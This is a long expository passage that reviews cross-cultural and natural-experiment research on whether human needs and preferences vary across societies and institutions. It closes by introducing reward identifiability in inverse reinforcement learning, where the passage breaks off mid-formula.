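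Tay and Diener found that in every region of the world, people who had met more of their needs, such as food, safety, friendship and respect, reported greater well-being. Having food and shelter best predicted how people rated their lives, while company and respect best predicted good feelings. Each need went with well-being largely regardless of whether people had met the others, so hungry people with friends tended to feel better than hungry people without them. This contrasts with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's proposal that people turn to friendship and respect mainly after securing food and safety.

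Respondents' mood may have affected their answers, and the polls asked only one or two questions about most needs. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues add in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (2014) that few studies of this kind checked whether the questions meant the same thing in each country. For example, a question about choosing how to spend one's time might suggest freedom in one language and idleness in another.

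Many cultural psychologists also think that people benefit mainly from what their society has taught them to value. Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues found some evidence for this in 1999. Satisfaction with oneself and one's freedom predicted life satisfaction better in individualist countries than elsewhere. But Deci and Ryan's theory implies that autonomy helps even people who don't value it.

To test this, Chen and colleagues asked nearly 700 students in Belgium and China how well their lives satisfied each of Deci and Ryan's three needs, and how important each need was to them. Students who felt more autonomous and competent had higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of depression, and this was just as true of students who attached little importance to those needs. Relatedness had no separate association with well-being once the researchers accounted for the other two. The Chinese students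 answered the three questions about autonomy rather inconsistently, which makes the autonomy result less reliable.

The researchers then wrote a better questionnaire and gave it to 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. This time, satisfaction of each of the three needs separately predicted well-being, and frustration of each predicted depressive symptoms. The strength of these associations didn't differ significantly between countries. It also didn't depend on how much students wanted a need met, although students with frustrated needs tended to want them met more.

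To make the comparison fair, the researchers had removed questions that worked differently in different countries. Two questions about autonomy fitted poorly in China, including one about feeling free to do things "my own way", perhaps because the Chinese wording suggested independence. Removing them is defensible, since Deci and Ryan define autonomy as acting willingly, but the finding of equal effects applies only to the parts of autonomy that students in all four countries understood in the same way.

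The samples were also too small to show that the effects were equal. The researchers used half of the students to develop the questionnaire, which left at most about 150 per country for the main test. With 130 students in each of two countries, the difference between a correlation of 0.5 in one and 0.3 in the other would just miss statistical significance.

*Needs and Well-Being Across Europe* (Martela et al., 2023) addressed the reliance on students by using representative samples from 27 countries, and found that the three needs predicted well-being there too. But Europeans mostly live under similar institutions. Chen and colleagues cite studies from Jordan, South Korea and China with similar results. They also cite studies in which Belgian, Chinese and Greek teenagers distinguished deciding for themselves from deciding willingly. In the studies of teenagers, willingness was the better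 predictor of well-being, as Deci and Ryan's theory predicts.

### Pleasant and unpleasant smells

Studies of smell have reached people with much less contact with the global economy. *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures* (Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues, 2022) tested 225 people from nine groups, including hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of Southeast Asia, farmers in the highlands of Ecuador, and city dwellers in Mexico and Thailand. Each person smelled ten pens, each containing a single kind of molecule, and ranked them from most to least pleasant. The researchers chose ranking because some of the groups don't normally use number scales.

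The molecule accounted for 41% of the variation in ranks, and culture for only 6%. Differences between individuals, including inconsistency in their answers, accounted for the other 54% (the figures exceed 100% because of rounding). Sharing a culture made very little difference to how often people agreed. By the researchers' measure of agreement, two people from the same culture agreed on which of two pens smelled better about 66% of the time, compared with about 64% for two people from different cultures.

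The researchers checked that their method could detect a strong effect of culture. When they rearranged the data to give every culture its own ranking of smells, culture accounted for 41% of the variation. When they shuffled people between cultures at random, culture still accounted for 2%, so part of the 6% in the real data may be chance. They also trained a model on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other substances. Its predictions for the ten test smells matched each group's average ranking better than a randomly chosen member's ranking did.

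However, the researchers chose the ten molecules to range from pleasant to unpleasant for New Yorkers. Had they chosen ten that New Yorkers found equally pleasant, the molecule would probably have explained much less of the variation in rankings. And because everyone had to assign the same ten ranks, the experiment couldn't detect a group that liked all the smells less. Arshamian and colleagues also accept that their data can't separate innate likings from ones that people everywhere learn from similar experiences.

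Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024) challenged the claim that odor preferences are universal in *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?* They compared ratings from 582 people, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Tsimane' farmers and foragers in Bolivia, Yali farmers in the highlands of New Guinea, Poles, and Malaysians. Overall, participants rated fruity smells highly. But the Yali liked onion much more than the others did, and their preferences didn't correlate significantly with those of any other group. The Tsimane' disliked coffee, which Poles and Malaysians enjoyed.

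The two sets of results are closer than this suggests. In the data from Sorokowski and colleagues, the smell alone explained 14% of the variation in ratings, and the population, meaning how much each group liked smells in general, explained 7%. A model that also let each population favour different smells explained 28%, so about 7% came from differences in which smells each population favoured. That is close to the 6% that Arshamian and colleagues attributed to culture. But it is half as large as the effect of the smell, compared with about a seventh in Arshamian and colleagues' data, so culture was relatively more important in the Sorokowski data. Some of the difference may come from the scales, since the Hadza and Yali chose among three answers and the other groups among five.

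Familiarity explained 37% of the variation among the four groups that rated familiarity, more than smell and population together. This suggests that people come to like the smells around them, though they may also be more likely to call a smell familiar when they like it.

Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, tested 394 people aged 3 to 81 among the Hadza, Scots, Pakistanis near Lahore, and the Dani of New Guinea. They reasoned that if culture gradually changes what people like, children, who have had less time to absorb a culture, should agree with one another more than adults do. They found no such pattern, and age explained less than 0.1% of the variation in odour ratings.

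This could mean that culture matters little, or that much of the learning happens before the age of three. Flavours from a mother's diet reach her baby before birth and through breast milk, so even a newborn's sense of smell may be partly learned. The experiment also had only a 13% chance of detecting an effect of age as small as the one it measured.

The four cultures ranked the 11 smells similarly, with average rankings correlating at 0.79, but differed in how strongly they disliked them. Fish came last in every group, yet on a scale from 0 to 100 the Hadza gave it 48 on average and the Pakistanis 14. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception* extended the comparison to qualities such as intensity and edibility. It attributed 8–10% of the variation among 909 people from 16 regions to where they came from, and found that region affected intensity more than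 pleasantness.

### Dividing money with a stranger

Smell is a favourable case for a shared biological basis of preferences because a molecule is the same wherever someone sniffs it. Fairness depends much more on what people expect of one another. Experimenters often study it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder, who knows the full sum. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play once, anonymously. If both cared only about money and knew this about each other, the responder would accept any offer above zero and the proposer would offer as little as possible.

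In the ultimatum game, university students most often offer half the money. Their average offer is between 40% and 45%, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time. The results hardly change when the stakes are as high as three months' income. But nearly all the early experiments used students, so they couldn't show whether this behaviour was human nature or something students had in common.

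Henrich (2000) compared a group in Los Angeles with the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. The Machiguenga offered much less and rejected almost no offers. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) extended the experiments to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga to nearly three-fifths among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The results didn't fit purely selfish play in any of the societies.

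How people made a living explained a substantial part of this range. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets, and in those where they gained more from cooperating outside the family. Hunters in Lamalera need a large crew to catch a whale, while a Machiguenga family can do most of its work alone. Within societies, age, sex, education and wealth didn't consistently predict behaviour.

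The result about markets is surprising because Bowles, one of the researchers, had argued that anonymous markets give people less reason to become honest. The result and his argument could both be right if markets teach people to treat strangers fairly while weakening their obligations to particular people. But it's hard to isolate one cause with only 15 societies, and the researchers had relied partly on their own judgement to rank the societies by contact with markets. In a second round of experiments, published in 2010, Henrich and other colleagues measured this contact by the share of their food that people bought. Offers were again higher where people bought a larger share.

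An offer in the ultimatum game also reflects a person's preferences only partly, because it depends on what she expects others to reject. Suppose a proposer has $100 and expects people to reject $20 half the time but always accept $40. Offering $20 would earn her 0.5 × $80 = $40 on average, and offering $40 would earn her $60, so she should offer $40 even if she cares only about herself. Among the Machiguenga, who rarely refuse, a selfish proposer should offer very little. In the dictator game, where the second player can't refuse, students most often give nothing and give only 20–30% on average. Some of what they offer in the ultimatum game is therefore probably meant to avoid rejection.

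Players may also apply customs that the game brings to mind. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. When the Orma of Kenya played a game of contributing to a common fund, they recognised it as *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for projects such as a school, and gave generously. Someone who gives generously for this reason might still keep most of the money in a setting that reminds them of a different custom.

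### Differences within and between countries

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measuring patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfair treatment. Countries differed substantially, but people within the same country differed even more, so nationality is a limited guide to what someone wants.

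This doesn't mean that the differences between countries are unimportant. Suppose two countries of equal size differ by 0.6 points in average altruism, and the standard deviation within each is 1. Each average is 0.3 from the overall average, so nationality accounts for

0.3² / (0.3² + 1²) = 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%

of the variation. Yet someone chosen at random from the more altruistic country will be more altruistic than someone chosen from the other about 66% of the time. A company that moved from one country to the other would notice the difference.

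Measurement error also makes nationality look less important. If careless answers and misread questions produce half of the variance within each country, nationality's share of the real variation is 0.09/0.59, or about 15%. The 54% that Arshamian and colleagues attributed to individuals likewise includes people's inconsistency as well as their tastes.

The survey's main weakness is that researchers chose the questions that best predicted how German students behaved in experiments with real money. The same questions may predict behaviour less well in rural Cambodia. Falk and colleagues also found that how preferences varied with age, sex and cognitive ability depended partly on the country, so a difference between older and younger Germans may not hold in Cambodia.

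### The dispute over mate preferences

Biological and social explanations have competed most directly over what people want in a partner. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss reasoned that pregnancy and nursing gave women more to gain from a partner who could provide, while men had more to gain from a partner with many fertile years ahead. He predicted that women everywhere would care more than men about a partner's financial prospects, and men more about looks and youth.

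For *Sex Differences in Human Mate Preferences* (1989), Buss surveyed 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. They rated 18 characteristics of a potential mate from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (indispensable) and gave the age difference they preferred. Women rated financial prospects significantly higher than men did in 36 of the 37 samples. Men rated looks higher than women did in all 37, though the difference was not statistically significant in three. In every sample, men on average preferred younger wives and women preferred older husbands.

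The size of these differences varied widely. Men in Zambia wanted a wife more than seven years younger than themselves, while men in Finland wanted one less than a year younger. Ratings of chastity varied more than those of any other characteristic, from high in China and India to very low in Sweden. Buss's samples overrepresented educated city dwellers, so some of the figures may be misleading.

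In *The Origins of Sex Differences in Human Behavior* (1999), the psychologists Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood offered another explanation for Buss's results. In their account, societies divide work between men and women, and people look for partners who suit the role they expect to have. A woman who expects to raise children at home has a reason to want a husband with a good income, and he has a reason to want a good housekeeper. Eagly and Wood trace the division of work partly to biology, including men's size and strength and women's pregnancies. But they don't think evolution gave men and women different preferences for partners.

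Eagly and Wood predicted that men and women would want more similar things in a partner where their roles were more similar. To test this, they compared Buss's data on mate preferences with United Nations measures of gender equality. In more equal countries, the sexes differed less in how much they valued earning power and housekeeping, and in the ages they preferred. The sex difference in how much people valued looks didn't follow this pattern, so social roles explained some of these differences better than others.

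Gender-equal countries also tend to be rich, and they often have other things in common. Norway, Sweden and Finland, for example, share so much history that they hardly count as three independent tests. Gangestad and Buss (1993) found that people in 29 cultures valued looks in a mate more where parasites were more common. They suggested that looks indicate resistance to disease. If so, this is a case of evoked culture, in which the same mechanism responds to different conditions.

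Kathryn Walter, Daniel Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with 14,399 people in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*. They again found that women cared more about financial prospects and men about looks, and that women preferred older partners and men younger ones. In more gender-equal countries, people's partners were closer to their own age. Otherwise, neither gender equality nor the prevalence of parasites reliably predicted what people wanted in a partner or how much the sexes differed.

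The replication therefore supports Buss's claim about the direction of the differences, but it weakens both explanations of why their size varies. It doesn't refute Eagly and Wood, because a sample of 45 countries could still miss a modest relationship. The new questionnaire also left out housekeeping, one of the preferences for which Eagly and Wood had found stronger results.

Armin Falk and Johannes Hermle found that sex differences in economic preferences, such as patience and altruism, were larger in richer and more gender-equal countries (*Study shows gender preferences differ more in countries that are more affluent*, 2018). Perhaps people with more money and freedom can act on preferences that poverty had suppressed, or perhaps men and women in rich countries enter different occupations, which then influence what they want.

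Agneta Herlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed many such comparisons in *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*. In countries with better living conditions, sex differences in personality tended to be larger, but sex differences in partner preferences tended to be smaller. The result for partner preferences is closer to what Eagly and Wood found than to what the 45-country replication found, so it remains unclear whether equality makes men's and women's partner preferences more similar.

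These studies mostly asked people what they wanted, which may differ from what pleases them. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (2025), Paul Eastwick and colleagues compared the two among 10,358 people in 43 countries. They estimated how much a quality mattered by how strongly it predicted people's opinions of actual partners. Looks mattered more than people had said, especially to women. Women had overstated how much earning potential mattered to them, and men had understated it. The sexes therefore differ less in what seems to please them than in what they say they want, which is what much of the dispute has been about.

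### Why the same data fit both explanations

Even perfect data on national averages might not settle the dispute. Suppose both sexes are born with one rule, that a partner's income matters more to people who can earn less themselves. Let e be a person's own earning prospects, from 0 to 1, and let the importance of a partner's income on Buss's scale be

w = 3 − 2e.

In an unequal country, e is 0.9 for men and 0.3 for women, so men rate a partner's income at 1.2 and women rate it at 2.4. In a more equal country, e is 0.9 for men and 0.8 for women, so men still rate it at 1.2 but women rate it at 1.4. The difference between the sexes is 1.2 in the first country and 0.2 in the second, though people's innate psychology is the same in both.

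Suppose instead that nobody is born with this rule. Without teaching, everyone would rate a partner's income at 1.2, but families teach their daughters to look for a provider, and they stress this more where women earn less. If the teaching adds twice the gap in earning prospects to a woman's rating, it adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in the unequal country and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in the more equal one. The two accounts predict the same averages, so surveying more countries wouldn't help us choose between them.

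Under Buss's theory, women's greater interest in a partner's income is partly innate, so some of it should remain even if men and women had equal economic prospects. Researchers can't observe this directly because men have had more economic power in every country they have surveyed. That inequality could also explain why women everywhere have this preference, even if the preference isn't innate.

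Comparing individuals within one country is more informative. If women apply the earnings rule to their own circumstances, those who expect high incomes should care less about a husband's income. Michael Wiederman and Elizabeth Allgeier (1992) found no such pattern among Americans. Their result counts against the simple rule and is what Buss would expect. Eagly and Wood could reply that a high-earning woman grew up with the same expectations of men as her neighbours. A better test would change people's prospects without changing their upbringing, as new laws and economic reforms sometimes do.

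The results from the ultimatum game are ambiguous in the same way. Whale hunters and Machiguenga farmers may share an innate, evolved tendency to be more generous when their living depends on cooperation. Or they may share only a general ability to learn local customs, and have learned different ones.

### The most and least uniform results

The percentages from these studies aren't directly comparable, because each depends on which smells, questions or countries the researchers chose. It's more useful to ask whether any society departed from the general pattern.

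| What researchers compared | Exceptions to the general pattern | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people with unmet needs fare worse | No world region | How many people had met each need |
| Direction of sex differences in preferred age | None of Buss's 37 samples | The preferred gap, from under one year to over seven |
| Order of smells by pleasantness | The Yali | How strongly people disliked fish, and which foods smelled good |
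| Offers in the ultimatum game | No society played purely selfishly | Average offers, from about a quarter to nearly three-fifths |
| Importance of chastity | No general pattern | From nearly indispensable to nearly irrelevant |

Harm from unmet needs, particularly for food and shelter, is the best candidate for something that does not vary across societies. The evidence for psychological needs is also fairly consistent, but it comes mostly from questionnaires, and hardly any comes from small-scale societies like those in the studies of smell. The broad ranking of smells by pleasantness has been tested in more varied societies, but with only ten or fifteen smells at a time.

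Preferences about chastity and the division of money varied most, as might be expected, since both depend heavily on what other people will approve of or punish. Men in every sample preferred younger wives, but the size of the preferred age gap differed greatly. Someone who knew only this shared preference could guess that a Finnish man would want a younger wife, but could easily be wrong by six years about how much younger.

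## Whether preferences change when institutions change

Zambia and Finland differ in so many ways that we can't tell from surveys which difference makes Zambian men prefer much younger wives. A country's institutions may have shaped its people's preferences, or those preferences may have shaped the institutions. A better test is to study institutions that changed for reasons unrelated to what the people living under them wanted. Wars and governments have produced a few such cases, and researchers in one German study created their own by choosing families at random.

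Even clear evidence that an institutional change altered people's choices doesn't show whether it altered their preferences. If a woman sells her shares after a crash, for example, an observer can't tell from the sale alone why she did it. She may value safety more than she used to. She may value it as much as before but now believe that shares are riskier. Or she may have decided that a state pension would make her safer than shares do, in which case she has changed only how she meets the same need.

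### Germany after reunification

The border between East and West Germany depended on where the Allied armies stood in 1945 and what their governments agreed, and Germans had no say in it. East Germans lived under a Communist regime until 1990, when the East adopted the West's economic and political system within months.

*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) compared East and West Germans using a large household survey. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans with similar incomes, education and jobs to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state".

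Part of this difference came from self-interest. The East was poorer and received large public transfers, and allowing for these removed about a quarter of the difference. Migration could also have contributed, since around three million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked an all-providing state may have been more likely to leave. But departures before 1961 can't explain why many of the people who stayed changed their answers after reunification.

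The difference was also much larger among older people. East Germans born after 1975 were 3 to 11 points more likely than West Germans of the same age to favour the state, while the gap was 21 to 49 points among those born by 1930. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln conclude that more years under Communism had a larger effect. This is plausible, but the oldest people had also grown up before the division, so any earlier difference between the regions would be strongest in them. Sascha Becker and colleagues have since argued that the regions did already differ, for example that the East had a larger working class before the war.

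Between 1997 and 2002 the gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. About two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed 20 to 40 years after reunification.

It didn't keep shrinking at that rate. The survey repeated the questions in 2017, and East Germans still favoured the state more. On support for the sick, the gap was 9.8 points, only 1.5 points smaller than in 2002. At that pace, closing it would take another

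9.8 ÷ (1.5 / 15) = 98 years.

This isn't a reliable forecast, because a change of 1.5 points in fifteen years is hard to distinguish from no change. But it does suggest that the earlier estimate was too optimistic. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the gap didn't narrow significantly after 2002. Individuals seem to have adjusted fairly quickly at first and then mostly stopped.

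Parents may also pass the difference on to their children. Germans born in the 1990s never lived under Communism, but those with an East German parent favoured a slightly larger role for the state than others their age. On most questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Being born in the East made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for where their parents came from. This suggests that families matter more here than surroundings, though fewer than 900 young people answered.

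The survey had no question about whether people wanted to be secure in sickness and old age, but presumably nearly everyone did. Doyal and Gough would call economic security the need, and a state pension or a private policy a satisfier. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how people's lives go. Communism may have made some of them care more about equality for its own sake, but we can't distinguish that from a belief that the state is better at providing security using these survey answers.

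### Courts and honesty in the Kuba Kingdom

A study from Central Africa comes closer to measuring a motive. In the early seventeenth century, an outsider named Shyaam united a group of villages into the Kuba Kingdom, which developed taxes, a police force, trial by jury and courts of appeal. Rivers formed the kingdom's borders, and the Lele lived across one of them. They had come to the region in the same migration as the central Kuba and shared a culture with them, but they never formed a state.

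In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) tested descendants of both groups and their neighbours in the city of Kananga. Everyone there now lives under the same police and courts, so any difference between the groups is more likely to come from the people themselves than from their current institutions.

Each participant sat alone in a tent with thirty banknotes, worth two or three days' wages, and a die with three black sides and three white. Before each roll, she silently decided which colour stood for herself and which for another party, such as a stranger from the city. She then put one note in the envelope of whichever party the roll favoured. Nobody else knew which colour she had picked, so she could cheat without being caught. But honest players would give away half the money on average, or 1,500 francs, so the researchers could estimate how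 much a whole group cheated.

On average, people gave away about 1,000 francs. The Kuba gave 88 francs less than everyone else, after adjustment for age, sex and the year of the experiment. The difference was 165 francs in the comparison that best fits the history, between 61 central Kuba and 44 Lele. In a separate game, 10% of the Kuba pocketed money when given the chance, compared with 3.8% of the others.

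Lowes and colleagues use a model by the economist Guido Tabellini to explain why good courts would make people less honest. In the model, parents care about how their children behave, and teaching them honesty takes effort. Suppose a father values his daughter's honest behaviour at 10 and needs a benefit of more than 4 to justify the effort of teaching her. Without courts, teaching raises the chance that she behaves honestly from 40% to 90%, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him, so he teaches her. If courts would make her behave honestly 80% of the time anyway, teaching adds only 10 percentage points, which is worth 1, so he doesn't teach her. Over generations, fewer people come to dislike cheating in itself, and this shows when they are alone in a tent.

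Kuba parents did consider it less important to teach children obedience and rule-following, but they valued imagination about as much as other parents did. This fits the model and goes against Foucault, who thought that people in modern states obey the law because they have absorbed it as their own norm.

If the explanation is right, an institution changed the weight people give to honesty, and the change has lasted for generations after the kingdom lost its independence. But the closest comparison includes only 105 people, and the theft figure depends on about eight Kuba. A more serious problem is that there was only one kingdom, so anything else that happened on one side of the river over four centuries could have had the same effect. Lowes and colleagues looked at migration, geography, present income and treatment by later governments, and found no sign that these explained the difference,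 though they can't have measured everything.

### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high school textbooks at different times. The government openly intended the politics course to shape students' views. Because each province switched with a particular entering class, students who started high school a year apart could study different books.

*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a 2013 survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University students to compare classes just before and after the switch to new textbooks in the same province. It adjusts for differences between those classes in the rest of the country. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. These attitudes shifted by about 10–20% of a standard deviation. With a shift of that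 size, a randomly chosen student who used the new books would be closer to the government's preferred view than one who used the old books roughly 53–56% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

For the median question, the new course persuaded about 8% of the students who would not otherwise have held the intended view. Students' sense of national identity hardly changed, and their support for environmental protection, if anything, moved away from the intended view. Those who took the new course were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, as one might expect of people who distrust markets, but their political behaviour didn't change significantly.

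Students' trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general stayed the same, which suggests that they weren't just telling the researchers what they thought a good citizen should say. If they had been, they would probably have expressed more trust in these too. Most of the changes look like changes in belief rather than preference. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who had used the new one were more likely to know that there are elections for village head. Similarly, a student who comes to think that officials are honest may want honest officials as much as she did before.

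The survey reached these students less than four years after they left school, so it's unclear how long the effects last. They were also an elite group, and another group might have been easier or harder to persuade.

### Mentors for primary school children

Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2017), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, tested whether changing who a child spends time with could make the child more considerate. They recruited 590 families in Bonn and Cologne with low incomes, little education or a single parent, and randomly selected 212 for a mentoring programme. Each child in the programme spent about one afternoon a week with a volunteer, usually a university student, doing things such as cooking or visiting a zoo. The mentoring lasted nine months on average and included no lessons in generosity.

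The researchers then combined three measures of prosociality: how much children gave away in experiments, how much they said they trusted people, and how considerate their mothers thought they were. Children from the selected families scored 27.3% of a standard deviation higher than those from families that weren't selected. This closed the gap with children from better-off homes, and the effect was still significant two years later. Because 26% of the selected children never got a mentor, the effect on those who did was probably larger, around 0.273/0.74, or 37% of a standard deviation.

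Random selection makes this the strongest causal evidence among these studies, though a mother who knew her child had a mentor might have rated the child more generously. The combined score also mixes preferences with beliefs, since giving away more suggests that a child cares more about other people's welfare, while trusting people more largely reflects a belief about how they will behave. Children without mentors also became more prosocial as they grew older, so the mentors seem to have strengthened a motive that was already developing.

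### Booms and crashes

Economic shocks can leave a mark even where institutions stay the same. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, used American surveys from 1960 to 2007 to compare people of different ages in the same year, who faced the same market but had lived through different ones. They summarised a person's experience as a weighted average of stock returns over her life. The return k years ago gets the weight

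w(k) = (age − k)^λ / Σ (age − j)^λ,

where the sum runs over every year of her life so far. They estimated λ from the data, and it was positive, so recent years count for more. If λ were 1, last year's return would have a weight of 2/age. A year in which shares did 30 points worse than usual would then lower the average by 2 points for someone aged 30, and by only 1 point for someone aged 60.

People who had experienced low returns said they were less willing to take financial risks, and were less likely to own shares. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of experienced returns raised the chance of owning shares by roughly ten percentage points. The effect of a bad year fades slowly and can still be visible decades later.

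The same people were also more pessimistic about future returns, which makes the result hard to interpret. Someone who expects shares to do badly will avoid them even if she is happy to take risks. She may also say she is unwilling to take financial risks because she is judging them by the poor returns she expects. The study therefore shows that experience changes financial behaviour and beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that people became more averse to risk.

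### How stable preferences are within a life

If preferences changed easily, people should give quite different answers when researchers retest them. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) examined this for attitudes to risk, giving 1,507 adults 39 measures. Participants said how willing they were to take risks, gambled for money, and reported how often they did risky things such as smoking. About six months later, 109 of them repeated the tests.

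People who said they took risks in one part of life tended to say so about others, and a general factor extracted from these answers was very stable over the six months. Choices in the gambles were less stable, and they correlated only weakly with the self-descriptions and even with one another. Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter (2015) found something similar over a longer period in rural Paraguay, where villagers' survey answers about social attitudes were fairly stable but their choices in experiments were not.

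The gap is sometimes narrower. To check their survey, Cantoni and colleagues had students choose between gambles and sure payments, and those who described themselves as more willing to take risks did take more. This link can be statistically clear but still weak. Answers to a general question may be more stable than choices between gambles because people draw on years of their own behaviour to answer it, while a single gamble depends on a few minutes' attention and some arithmetic.

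Retest correlations can mislead in both directions. If a person's preference never changes but each measurement adds random error, the correlation between two tests is

r = V_P / (V_P + V_E),

where V_P is the variance of the real preference across people and V_E is the variance of the error. When the two are equal, r is 0.5 although nobody has changed. So the low correlations between repeated gambles don't prove that people's attitudes to risk are unstable.

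Preferences can change even when the correlation between earlier and later scores is high. Suppose three people score 2, 4 and 6 for their trust in the state, and then live through a change of regime that raises everyone's trust by 3. They now score 5, 7 and 9. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect it. Frey's results and the German ones are therefore compatible, since people may keep their positions relative to one another while the average changes.

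### Communal child-rearing in the kibbutzim

Sceptics of the structuralist view often reply that reformers have tried to remake human motives and failed. Israel's kibbutzim are a fairer test than most, because their members joined freely and kept trying for generations. For much of the twentieth century, most kibbutzim raised children in communal houses, where they slept from infancy. The children typically spent a few hours a day with their parents. The founders hoped to free women from housework and to make the family less important than the community.

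In *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975), Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher reported that women who had grown up under communal child-rearing wanted more time with their own children, and that mothers were prominent in the campaign to have children sleep at home. By the end of the 1990s, the kibbutzim had given up communal sleeping.

Communal sleeping also seems to have affected the children. Abraham Sagi and colleagues (1994) compared infants who slept in the communal houses with infants who had similar care during the day but slept at home. Of those who slept at home, 80% were securely attached to their mothers, meaning roughly that they turned to her for comfort and settled after a short separation, compared with 48% of those who slept in the communal houses. The study included only about fifty infants, but the two groups differed mainly in where they slept.

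This is good evidence that parents' wish to be near their children, and infants' need for a dependable caregiver, can persist under an institution designed to make them less important. Even in the communal houses, nearly half of the infants formed secure attachments to mothers they didn't see at night.

The kibbutz is weaker evidence about men's and women's roles. Women did nearly all the work in the children's houses, so children never saw childcare as a job for both sexes. As kibbutzim grew richer, they could also afford homes with room for children, and members had always known how families lived elsewhere. A structuralist can argue that the founders changed less than they thought.

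Not all attempts to change what people want have failed. Kibbutz members shared their incomes equally for decades, and most kibbutzim moved away from this only after a debt crisis in the 1980s. The members had mostly chosen that life, which makes their willingness to share less surprising, but their children grew up in it and many stayed. People also tend to overlook attempts that succeeded. Few think of compulsory schooling as an attempt to change what children want, perhaps because it has worked so well.

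### How fast preferences move

| What changed | Length of exposure | Difference found | Time of the latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist rule in East Germany | Up to 45 years | 14.5–17 points more support for the state in 1997 | 27 years after it ended; smaller but still present |
| A state in the Kuba Kingdom | Many generations | 88–165 francs less given away, out of 3,000 | About four centuries after it began |
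| Chinese politics textbooks | Three years of school | 10–20% of a standard deviation on several attitudes | Less than four years after school |
| A mentor | About nine months | 27% of a standard deviation in prosociality | Two years after the programme |
| Stock returns | A lifetime | Roughly ten points in share ownership | Decades after the returns |

These figures use different units, so they can't be combined into a single rate of change. But a new influence can produce a modest, measurable change within a year, at least in children. Removing the influence doesn't reverse the change at the same rate. By 2017, most East Germans had lived under West German institutions for longer than a Chinese student spends at school, and their views still differed from those of West Germans. A system that learned East Germans' views in 1997 would have been somewhat out of date by 2002, but not much more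 so by 2017 in how it placed them relative to West Germans.

None of these studies found people who had stopped needing food, safety or company. This is only weak evidence that those needs are stable, because the researchers weren't looking for such people. A survey about pensions, for example, would not show whether people had lost their need for friends.

A rough calculation shows that the absence of such cases from the five studies is only weak evidence that a need is permanent. Suppose some institution could abolish the need, and each study had a 5% chance of coming across a case and noticing it. The chance that all five would find no case is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the need were permanent, that chance would be 100%. Finding no case therefore raises the odds that the need is permanent by a factor of only 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

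The kibbutzim are stronger evidence because their founders deliberately put pressure on one motive, the wish for close family ties. If communal houses had an even chance of removing that wish, assuming it can be removed at all, then its survival doubles the odds that it is permanent. That is real evidence, but it is too weak to persuade someone who began with serious doubts.

A change in what people want wouldn't show that their needs had changed, since people can need what they don't want. To show that an institution had removed the need for company, researchers would have to find people who had grown up under it and could live alone without suffering from it. Human physiology is a reason to expect that no institution will produce people who can go without food. For autonomy, the main evidence is still the questionnaires, which cover only a small part of the ways people could live.

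## Whether a learner can separate stable needs from social influence in behaviour

Even if people everywhere need food, safety and company, and no institution will ever change that, a system that learns from behaviour would still have to infer those needs from actions that also depend on wages, customs and mistakes. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have studied when this kind of inference can succeed. They call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data could single it out.

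### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the basic problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They gave the observer every advantage: the observer knows what a person does in every situation, what each action leads to, and that she always takes the best action available. Even so, infinitely many reward functions may fit her behaviour, as Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell proved that her behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

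(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

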